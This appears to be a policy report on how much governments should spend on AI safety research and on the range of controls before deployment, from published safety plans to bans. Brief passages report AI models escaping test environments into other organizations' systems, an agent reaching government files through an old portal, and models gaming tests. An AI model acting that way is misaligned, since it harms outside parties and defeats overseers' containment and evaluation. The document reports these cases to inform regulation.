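Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones first fills in the formula with rough, cautious guesses. He takes 0.01 for effectiveness and 1 per cent for the risk. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is around 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. That gives

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

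so the country should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. The rough answer is therefore over $550 billion a year, nearly three times what the federal government spends on research of every kind.

The full model replaces the guess about effectiveness with a curve relating spending to risk. Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of the 1 per cent risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

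A 1 per cent chance of losing a life worth $10 million is equivalent to a loss of $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person. This is why it can make sense to pay that much for a third of a percentage point. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
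| Risk is 0.1% | 0 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of it | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 10% of it | 0 |

Better value for money can lower the best budget. At 80 per cent, the best budget is smaller than in the baseline because less money is enough to remove most of the risk.

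All these figures ignore future generations. If Jones counts as many future people as are alive today, the baseline rises to 29.5 per cent.

### When the best amount is nothing

Jones gives a quick test for whether to spend anything. It multiplies the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the number of years available (10) and the most that people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, measured in years of income (0.6):

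0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3

Spending is worthwhile only if the result is above 1. If money were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

The value of life is the best-established input, since American agencies already use it when they write health and safety rules. The size of the risk is a matter of opinion. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, so 1 per cent is low by comparison.

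Nobody has measured how much safety spending reduces the probability of extinction, so estimates of its effectiveness are little more than guesses. Jones ran 10 million simulations with random inputs, letting the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate range from 0 to 99 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in 33 per cent of the simulations.

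The best level of spending was at least 1 per cent of GDP in another 65 per cent of the simulations, and fell in between in fewer than 2 per cent. This all-or-nothing pattern arises because Jones assumes that returns fall so slowly that the thousandth billion dollars works almost as well as the first. In real research the best projects tend to run out much sooner. If a few cheap projects worked and nothing else did, the right budget might be a few billion dollars, a result the model almost never produces.

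The zeros are also a weaker argument for doing nothing than they seem, because a government has to decide before it knows which simulation is closest to the truth. If a dollar of safety spending has a one in three chance of achieving nothing and a two in three chance of doing $3 of good, it does $2 of good on average, so the government should spend it.

These percentages cover any spending that lowers the risk, not just research, and Jones's comparison with Covid-19 is mostly about lost economic activity. He also assumes that someone will build advanced AI, and leaves how much risk to accept to a separate model. He told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

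### What people pay to avoid extinction

The economist Judith Chevalier, replying to Jones in *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), agrees that society should invest significantly more in making AI safe. But she doubts that $10 million a life reflects what governments will pay to prevent extinction, and uses asteroids as a test case.

Chevalier estimates, generously, that the United States has spent $3 billion on defence against asteroids. She guesses that this lowered the probability of losing the whole American population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That amounts to about 4,000 lives on average in a population of 340 million, or roughly $0.75 million per life. Jones's equivalent figure, for people who are ten years older when the danger arrives, is $7.5 million. Using Chevalier's figure in the quick test lowers the result from 3 to 0.3, and the best spending on AI risk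 to zero.

The asteroid budget is better evidence of how politicians behave than of what lives are worth. Chevalier suggests that the public may find it hard to judge very small probabilities, and expects the problem to be worse for AI, where even experts disagree about the odds.

Her other objection is that countries can free-ride, because a safer AI system protects people everywhere, whoever paid for the research. Suppose a country has a tenth of America's population and the same income per person. The same share of its income buys a tenth as much safety, so its result in the quick test is also 0.3. Acting alone, it should spend nothing, although its citizens would gain if every country paid. Safety research is therefore well suited to international funding, or to large countries paying for it first.

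Jones also compares safety spending only with private consumption, although a government could spend the same money on something else. A commenter on a forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), points out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, 2,000 times less than $10 million. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to most of what rich countries buy, including much of their medical research.

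### What worries AI researchers

A survey from University College London seems to show that few AI researchers share Jones's concern. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 per cent of the answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

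The researchers emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024. The response rate of 7.6 per cent includes everyone who started the survey. The analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3 per cent of those invited, and 3,718 of them answered this question. More than three quarters worked in universities or research organizations, and the survey was available only in English. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose to take part may not be typical.

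The headline figure depends on how the answers were sorted. Another 4.0 per cent were about keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control, which is the aim of much safety research. Together the two groups make up as much as 7.4 per cent, not far below misinformation at 8.8 per cent.

The survey does not contradict Jones, because a person's main worry is weak evidence of how likely they think other dangers are. Someone can put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. Jones's baseline needs a risk of only 1 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask for such probabilities, because the surveys treat researchers as forecasters and hide the researchers' uncertainty. That is a fair criticism of the 5 and 10 per cent estimates, but it does not provide a better figure for Jones's model.

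The survey is good evidence that AI researchers' worries varied widely in mid-2024, and that 87 per cent of them thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. It cannot show what they think now, because they answered more than two years before AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics. Opinions may have shifted as the systems improved, since researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were already more likely to worry about extinction or control (5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of the others).

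The results are more useful for dividing a safety budget than for setting its size. A funder that relied on them would spend heavily on preventing criminal use and misinformation as well as on keeping control of future systems.

### Where does a third come from?

A simpler proposal is to give safety a fixed share of AI research money. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) calls for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Its 25 signatories included some of the world's best-known AI researchers. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement of a joint statement from October 2023, calls for the same fraction from companies and for governments to fund academic and non-profit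 safety research in at least the same proportion.

Bengio and colleagues give only one reason for choosing a third, that it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". That is true only if another third goes to something other than safety or capabilities. If the remaining two thirds all went to capability research, it would get twice as much as safety. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author, called a third the minimum in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*.

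Bengio and colleagues make a stronger case for increasing safety spending than for setting it at a third of the budget. They cite estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI papers are about safety, and argue that making models larger will not by itself solve the main safety problems. A field that small may well have good projects that lack funding, but these could run out at 10 per cent of the budget or still be plentiful at 50 per cent.

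Outsiders can understand a fixed share, and it makes safety funding grow automatically with capability funding. But "safety and ethical use" is broad enough that a company could count much of its ordinary quality control toward the share.

### What governments spend now

Britain has one of the larger public programmes. The science ministry (DSIT, 2025) planned £66 million for its AI Security Institute in 2025–26, then £60 million a year for four years. The institute studies what advanced AI can do and tests ways of reducing the risks. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the £240 million for those four years is part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan.

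The institute's budget will stay at £60 million a year while UKRI's targeted AI programme grows. That is equivalent to 42 per cent of the programme's budget in 2026–27 and 15 per cent in 2029–30. Over the four years, the institute's budget and UKRI's targeted AI money add up to about £1.8 billion. A third of that would be about £600 million, two and a half times what the institute will receive. The gap in safety funding is smaller than this, because some of UKRI's money will also pay for safety research.

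The institute also funds outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000, enough to fund 25 projects at the maximum amount.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. Congress gave it $10 million for 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more. The White House wants to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million in 2027, and the request for AI work at its parent agency, NIST, includes 34 new posts, according to the House Science Committee. NIST (2026) gives slightly higher figures of $11 million for 2026 and $28 million for 2027.

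The US government spent $4.2 billion on AI research in 2025, a third of which would be $1.4 billion. CAISI's budget is less than 1 per cent of that third. Other agencies support some safety research through ordinary grants, but they would have to spend well over $1 billion on it to make up the difference.

More money for CAISI has support in both the White House and Congress. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). A draft bill in June would have authorized $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Later that month, a House committee approved a separate bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

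A bigger budget would not guarantee more public knowledge. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes the US government's AI safety centre as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff now report informally to the White House.

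### Are there enough researchers?

Funding can grow faster than the number of people able to use it. If each safety researcher cost $500,000 a year, including computing, 1 per cent of American GDP would pay for 620,000 of them. A workforce that large does not exist, and a sudden increase in funding would mostly raise salaries or attract people with little relevant skill.

Much smaller increases look manageable. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of safety and security research. For each area they knew, the specialists judged whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant progress. Of the 53 who took part, 52 thought at least one area met both standards.

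Six of the ten most promising areas were about testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or deceiving people. Monitoring AI agents also ranked near the top. Eight areas, including protecting models from theft and understanding in detail how models reason, were important but too hard for $10 million. O'Brien and colleagues think these need larger programmes over several years.

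The evidence is thin. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 people, but only three or four rated some of the top areas. They recruited mainly people who had published in those areas, which means many of the specialists were judging their own field. Weinberg saw the same problem in asking oceanographers whether oceanography needed more money.

Funding all 105 areas in the survey at $10 million each over two years would cost $525 million a year. That is about 50 times CAISI's budget, but little more than a third of the $1.4 billion that the one-third rule implies for the United States, and less than 0.002 per cent of US GDP. A government could start at that level, pay to train new researchers at the same time, and increase the budget as they entered the field.

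### Safety work that makes AI more capable

Some safety research could increase the danger. Suppose a new way of controlling models makes any given model 10 per cent less dangerous, but also leads companies to deploy models that are 15 per cent more dangerous. The total danger then rises by 3.5 per cent (0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035).

This is also a problem for the one-third rule. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models how a company should divide its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In Gan's simulations, committing to a fixed share for safety before anyone knows how well the research will work has little downside, unless safety work also advances capability. Gan also notes that outsiders can see how much computing power a company uses, and often whether it is training a model or serving customers, but find it harder to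 tell safety research from capability research.

Companies already have a reason to pay for safety work that also improves their products. Public funders are less likely to pay for work that companies would have funded anyway if they choose projects with little commercial value, such as a test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

### Should companies pay?

Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay for safety research when the companies that create the risk can afford to study it. Companies fund some of this research, but competition discourages them from doing enough. Jones described this to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company expects the others to race ahead even if it slows down.

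Voluntary promises can also shrink as a share of a company's computing power. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20 per cent of today's amount will be 2.5 per cent of its total in three years.

A regulator could instead require companies to use a share of their computing power for safety. In Gan's baseline, a company uses 50 per cent for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers. Taking the extra computing power for safety from customers gives them a worse service but leaves the pace of AI development unchanged. Taking it from capability research delays new models, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better AI.

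Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Taking the extra computing power from customers, and using more of it early, cuts this to 51 per cent. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service over 18 months. These results depend on invented assumptions about how well safety research works, so they have the same weakness as Jones's.

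Jones raises the possibility of a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. A levy of 0.2 per cent on the capital spending that the four largest technology companies planned for 2026 would raise up to about $1.5 billion, just over a third of federal AI research spending. Companies would pay, but public funders would choose the projects, including tests whose results a company might prefer not to publish.

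## What counts as a control before deployment

Controls before deployment range from a published safety plan to a ban on a whole class of systems. Most American and European rules are near the mild end. They require plans, tests or reports, but none formally makes a developer wait for permission to release a model. Several proposals from 2026 would change that, including some from AI companies.

### Six measures, from mildest to strictest

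| Measure | Who decides if the system is safe enough | What triggers it | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety plan | The developer | Reaching a certain size, or releasing a model | A fine for having no plan or not following it |
| Testing by the developer | The developer | A planned release | A fine for skipping the test, but a bad result blocks nothing |
| Testing by outsiders | The developer, after outsiders report | A planned release or a fixed date | The regulator or the public learns of the problem, but the release can go ahead |
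| Approval before release | A regulator | The developer's application | The model stays unreleased until the developer fixes it |
| A licence to train | A regulator | A planned training run above a set size | Training cannot start |
| Prohibition until safety is shown | A legislature, guided by scientists | Any attempt to build the banned kind of system | Nobody may build it |

Suppose a test shows, two weeks before release, that a new model gives useful help with making a biological weapon. If the law requires only a published plan, the developer must do what the plan says, which may be very little. If the law requires a test, the developer knows about the danger and perhaps the public does too, but the release can still go ahead. If a regulator must approve the release, it would refuse until the developer had fixed the problem. Under a licence to train or a prohibition, the model might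 never have existed.

The biggest step is from outside testing to approval, because a release that would go ahead if the regulator did nothing now has to wait. An understaffed regulator will therefore miss dangerous models under a testing rule and delay safe ones under an approval rule.

A regulator deciding whether to license training has to judge the company, including its security and its plans for stopping if something goes wrong, because there is no model to test yet. A prohibition is stricter. It applies to every company, however careful, until there is evidence about the whole class of systems.

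On a strong reading, "proven" requires independent confirmation, which outside testing can provide. But the release depends on that confirmation only if the control is approval or something stricter.

This ranking assumes that every measure is compulsory. A company may more easily ignore a voluntary outside test than a compulsory plan backed by fines.

### Plans in California and tests in Europe

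The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, mainly requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. They must also report on a model's risks when they release it. The plan must explain how the company secures unreleased models and governs their internal use, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

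SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety for models, so a company could comply fully by promising very little in its plan and keeping that promise. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the law "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

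Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks plans are too weak. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that all three leading developers have retreated from their own commitments or found ways around them. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, published a template for such plans, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice, but said it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

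The best defence of SB 53 is that regulators don't yet know what an adequate plan looks like. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies' expertise to design safety practices and gives public bodies ways to check companies' claims. This should produce evidence for later rules. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers to test their models. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that pose a "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations does. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) reports that developers must evaluate these models, try to make them misbehave, and document the results. The European Commission can demand a model's code and weights, appoint its own experts, and fine a developer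 up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €3 billion, which is thousands of times the maximum in California.

The Commission can also require a company to withdraw a dangerous model, but companies do not need its approval before releasing a model. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice send the Commission a safety report before release, but do not have to wait for a reply.

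### The White House's voluntary hacking tests

In June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that set up voluntary outside testing. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Under the order, the section that sets up this testing cannot be used to create a compulsory licence or approval.

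Officials finished the testing framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only companies that might take part would learn the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model has to do to fail, or what happens if it does.

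In practice the government has acted more like a regulator with approval power. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model widely on 9 July, after the administration agreed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the tests are now voluntary in name only, because other companies saw what happened to Anthropic.

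The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the GPT-5.6 launch supports its argument. The Anthropic case is slightly different because the government withdrew models that were already available, which is a recall rather than a prior control. In both cases the government could block a model but had published no standard for approving one. Without a published standard, developers cannot prepare for the government's review, and the public cannot tell whether the government is deciding fairly.

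### The Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 combines testing by developers with checks by outsiders. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
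- an external auditor who checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees all of this

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies later agreed that each must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The board committee should also aim to have met by then.

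None of these dates is tied to the release of a model, so a company could launch its most powerful system on 30 December with no auditor and still keep every promise. The auditor is also due a month before the company needs to have any minimum standards to audit, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. If the auditor finds a problem, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it, but the accord, which Trump called morally binding, creates no legal duty to do so.

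The accord could still become the basis for stricter rules. It says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and by then the companies would already have the staff and auditors that a law would require.

### Outside tests that could block a release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a stricter system in an essay in June 2026. Qualified outsiders would have to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could block models that posed an unacceptable risk. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes these ideas as going far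 beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington at the time.

The detailed version is less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of plane until a regulator certifies it. Under the framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, a developer would test each major new model itself and publish the results. An independent evaluator would regularly review the developer's overall risk report, published at least every six months. A model released just after a review could therefore be in use for months before the next review.

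The agency would step in only if something went wrong. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic presents these as options and suggests governments could start with a lighter version.

In one version, the agency could act only on a specific violation, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or evaluator. Its own opinion that a model was dangerous would not be enough. This protects companies from arbitrary decisions but gives the evaluator a great deal of influence. Companies would have a strong incentive to pick lenient evaluators, so Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random.

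Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) is clearer about timing. The company wants compulsory government testing before the release of models that advance the frontier, and a debate about whether to ban the most dangerous capabilities altogether.

Mills reports that Australia's bill would also require frontier AI companies operating there to allow independent evaluation of their models and notify the government quickly of incidents. Requiring companies to allow an evaluation is weaker than requiring their models to pass it, and parliament has not yet passed the bill. Australian officials cite a case in which an OpenAI agent got into government files through an old Medicare data portal.

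Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body in July 2026. It could write the tests that all these systems need, but it would count as a control only if companies had to join and it could stop a release, which usually takes a law.

### Government examiners and hazard levels

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, would have government examiners check whether each developer followed its safety plan and whether the plan met a federal minimum. SB 53 leaves out the second check. If the examiners and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, the developer would have to stop until the dispute was resolved, which is close to requiring approval, but only in disputed cases.

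The blueprint also includes an emergency power to halt training, internal use or release. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Such a power is useful alongside a prior control but cannot replace one, because it works only if officials notice the danger in time.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes matching safeguards to the level of danger. Government agencies would have six months to define hazard levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The levels would follow the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. The four biosafety levels range from work that scientists can do at an open bench to work that may require full-body suits with their own air supply. Independent examiners would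 work inside AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants.

A hazard scale for AI would avoid imposing the same burden on every model. But while a laboratory usually knows which virus it is about to handle, a developer learns how dangerous a model is only by training and testing it. The scale would therefore need a provisional level for unfinished models, based on a forecast of what they will be able to do.

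All these proposals need testers who mostly don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, finds that the measurement methods, the thresholds and the institutions that would do the assessing still have to be built. Anthropic and ARI both admit that there is a shortage of independent evaluators, and ARI proposes that the government do all the examining at first. It is also unclear whether even good testers could get reliable results.

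### Bans and control over training

The strictest proposal with wide support is an October 2025 statement organized by the Future of Life Institute. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable.

The statement is short and leaves a legislature to decide what would meet those conditions. Public support could mean a poll, a referendum or an ordinary vote in parliament. Scientific consensus is harder, because scientists would have to agree that a system was safe before anyone had built it. They could study weaker systems or try to prove mathematically that a design was controllable, but perhaps neither would convince enough of them. Supporters can fairly reply that the lack of a convincing case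 for safety is a reason not to build the system.

A ban also has to define what it prohibits. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, makes this point about proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI. It is unclear whether a company would break the rule by using a coding agent to improve its training software, or by letting the agent run experiments and choose the best results. Lorica is sceptical of new regulation in general, but anyone drafting a ban would have to answer these questions.

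In December 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a draft law, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety testing before powerful systems are used or deployed, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

Other proposals would give governments control over training without banning it. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants an independent American regulator to control the development of dangerous systems while specialized AI continues to spread. An earlier federal proposal, the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, would have put hardware, development and deployment under federal oversight. Overseeing hardware makes training licences easier to enforce, because a large training run needs thousands of chips, which are hard to hide.

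### Which developers a rule covers

Most of these rules and proposals apply based on how much computation is used to train a model, often together with a measure of the company's size.

| Rule or proposal | Operations in training | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (safety plans) | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | More than 10²⁵ | No minimum |
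| Anthropic | More than 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion spent on AI research and development |
| ARI | At least 10²⁶ | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year |

A model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train would count as a systemic risk in Europe but not as a frontier model in California. Computation is a practical trigger because it is easy to measure in advance, but it is a poor measure of danger. If better methods cut the computation needed for the same ability to a tenth, a model that once needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need 2 × 10²⁵ and fall below the California threshold. ARI and Anthropic both expect to need thresholds based on what models can do.

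Rules also have to define the harm they are meant to prevent. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, uses the same figures as California: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that caused many small harms, such as a million frauds of $2,000 each, might do $2 billion of damage without meeting that definition.

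### Weights that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can withdraw the model when a problem appears. If the developer publishes them, other people can keep their copies forever and modify them.

Many of the proposals rely on correcting mistakes after release. ARI's recall orders and Anthropic's limits on models already in use could work well for a model that runs on the developer's computers, but they would not delete downloaded copies. Publishing weights therefore calls for stricter controls before release than offering the same model as an online service. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases as a separate gap in British law.

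Someone with the weights can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards, so testers should examine the most dangerous version that a determined user could make. The rules often won't cover the person who does the retraining. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation, and removing safeguards takes far less.

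A developer could offer the model online for a few months first, then publish the weights if nothing went wrong. That would catch some problems, but not those that appear only after someone removes the safeguards, which users of the online version cannot do.

Open weights have one advantage for safety, which is that any researcher can study them without the company's permission. This partly makes up for the shortage of official evaluators, but most of that research happens after release, when it is too late to recall the model.

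### Use inside the company

The proposals treat internal use differently. ARI defines deployment to include it, and the Future of Life Institute's draft covers systems that are "used or deployed". Anthropic's framework would include internal models in the regular risk reports if they were substantially riskier than those being sold. The White House's testing period comes before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, so it doesn't apply to models that never leave the company.

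Even testing before any internal use can come too late if a model breaks out of the test environment. Mascellino reports four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organizations' systems this way, and OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents during testing. A good rule would therefore require developers to have secure containment in place before they begin dangerous tests.

Internal use has no launch date, so a rule has to tie the check to another event. Lorica thinks it would be more practical to require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model had met them. A rule could instead apply when a company first lets a model change important code or start a training run without a person's approval. Companies can record these permissions, and an examiner could check the records.

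ARI would also have developers tell the government every quarter how much of their research AI was doing, and report any major change within four business days. These reports would give officials a chance to use their emergency power, but would not by themselves stop a risky use.

### A small update to an approved model

Developers change their models too often for a full review of every change to be practical, but small changes add up. Suppose each update makes a model 4 per cent more dangerous, and the rule requires a new review only when the danger rises by 10 per cent. If the regulator compares each update with the version just before it, no update will trigger a review, and after ten updates the model will be 48 per cent more dangerous than the version the regulator approved (1.04¹⁰ = 1.48). If the regulator compares each update with the last version it reviewed, the third update will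 trigger a new review (1.04³ = 1.12).

Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would have to publish new test results for a model that was "materially more capable" than any it had previously deployed. A series of small updates might never meet that condition, because each would be only slightly more capable than the one before. The risk reports every six months should eventually show the cumulative change, but a simple fix would be to compare each update with the last model that had published results.

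Aviation has had the same problem. American regulators approved Boeing's 737 Max as a change to a plane they had first certified in 1967. The Max's new flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

A model can also become more dangerous without changes to its weights, for example if a developer gives it internet access or removes a filter that blocks questions about viruses. Anthropic's framework handles part of this well, since it would require new results when a developer deploys a model with materially weaker safeguards than before. An approval should therefore cover the model together with its safeguards and the tools it can use.

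Some updates make a model safer, and a long review would leave people using the more dangerous version. If a developer finds that its model will explain how to make a nerve agent, it should be able to block those answers the same day and have the change reviewed afterwards.

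## Is it better to wait or to learn from use?

Waiting is better if tests can reveal a danger before people rely on a system, or if the first failure could be too big to undo. Learning from use is better if the harm appears only in use and people can stop using the system once they see it. Economists who have modelled this choice for AI reach opposite conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm.

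### The argument for controls first

The economic argument for controlling AI before deployment has four premises:

1. Some of the harm may be irreversible.
2. Developers do not bear all of it.
3. Waiting yields information about the harm.
4. The information is worth more than the delay costs.

Suppose a system would bring $1 billion of benefits in its first year, all of which would go to its developer. There is a 10 per cent chance that it will do $30 billion of permanent damage, of which the developer would have to pay $5 billion. The expected damage is $3 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $500 million of it, so it launches the system at once. If a year of testing were sure to reveal the danger, waiting would save society $3 billion on average and cost $1 billion in lost benefits.

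Waiting would not be worth it if the tests would catch only a quarter of such dangers, because it would save $750 million and cost $1 billion. It would also not be worth it if people could switch the system off after $2 billion of damage, because the expected damage would then be only $200 million. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, it would choose to wait even without a law requiring it.

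### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch from an old technology to a new one, sector by sector. The new technology improves faster but may have a hidden danger. If the danger becomes real, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology is by then, and some sectors cannot switch back.

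In their main example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger exists. If it does, it takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology are then stuck with it. As long as nothing goes wrong, people become more confident that the technology is safe. The chance of danger after *t* years is

0.2e^(−0.05t) ÷ (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

which falls to 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. Each sector should switch once the gain from using the technology now outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with it later. The least dangerous sectors should therefore go first.

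The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent, the best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If it improves by 3.8 per cent, the best path takes almost 60.

This happens because a more capable technology also does more damage. In the most dangerous sector, the damage is five times the sector's output, so a sector that is stuck loses a net 4 for every 1 it produces. The loss grows with the technology, and Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future by 4 per cent a year. For a sector producing 1 today, the value of all those losses is

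4 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026) = 286 at the slower rate

4 ÷ (0.04 − 0.038) = 2,000 at the faster rate

The result holds only for large damage. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, faster progress calls for faster adoption.

The long waits also depend on the less obvious assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Under that assumption, no sector should switch for about 18 years at the slower rate or 9 years at the faster one. If the new technology started out 50 per cent better and then improved at the slower rate, about 12 per cent of sectors should switch immediately and all of them within 29 years, according to the same formula. AI is already much better than older methods at some tasks, so the case for waiting is weaker for those tasks.

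The model also cannot handle growth above the discount rate, because the benefits would then be infinite. It is therefore of little use for assessing forecasts that AI will raise growth to 10 per cent a year.

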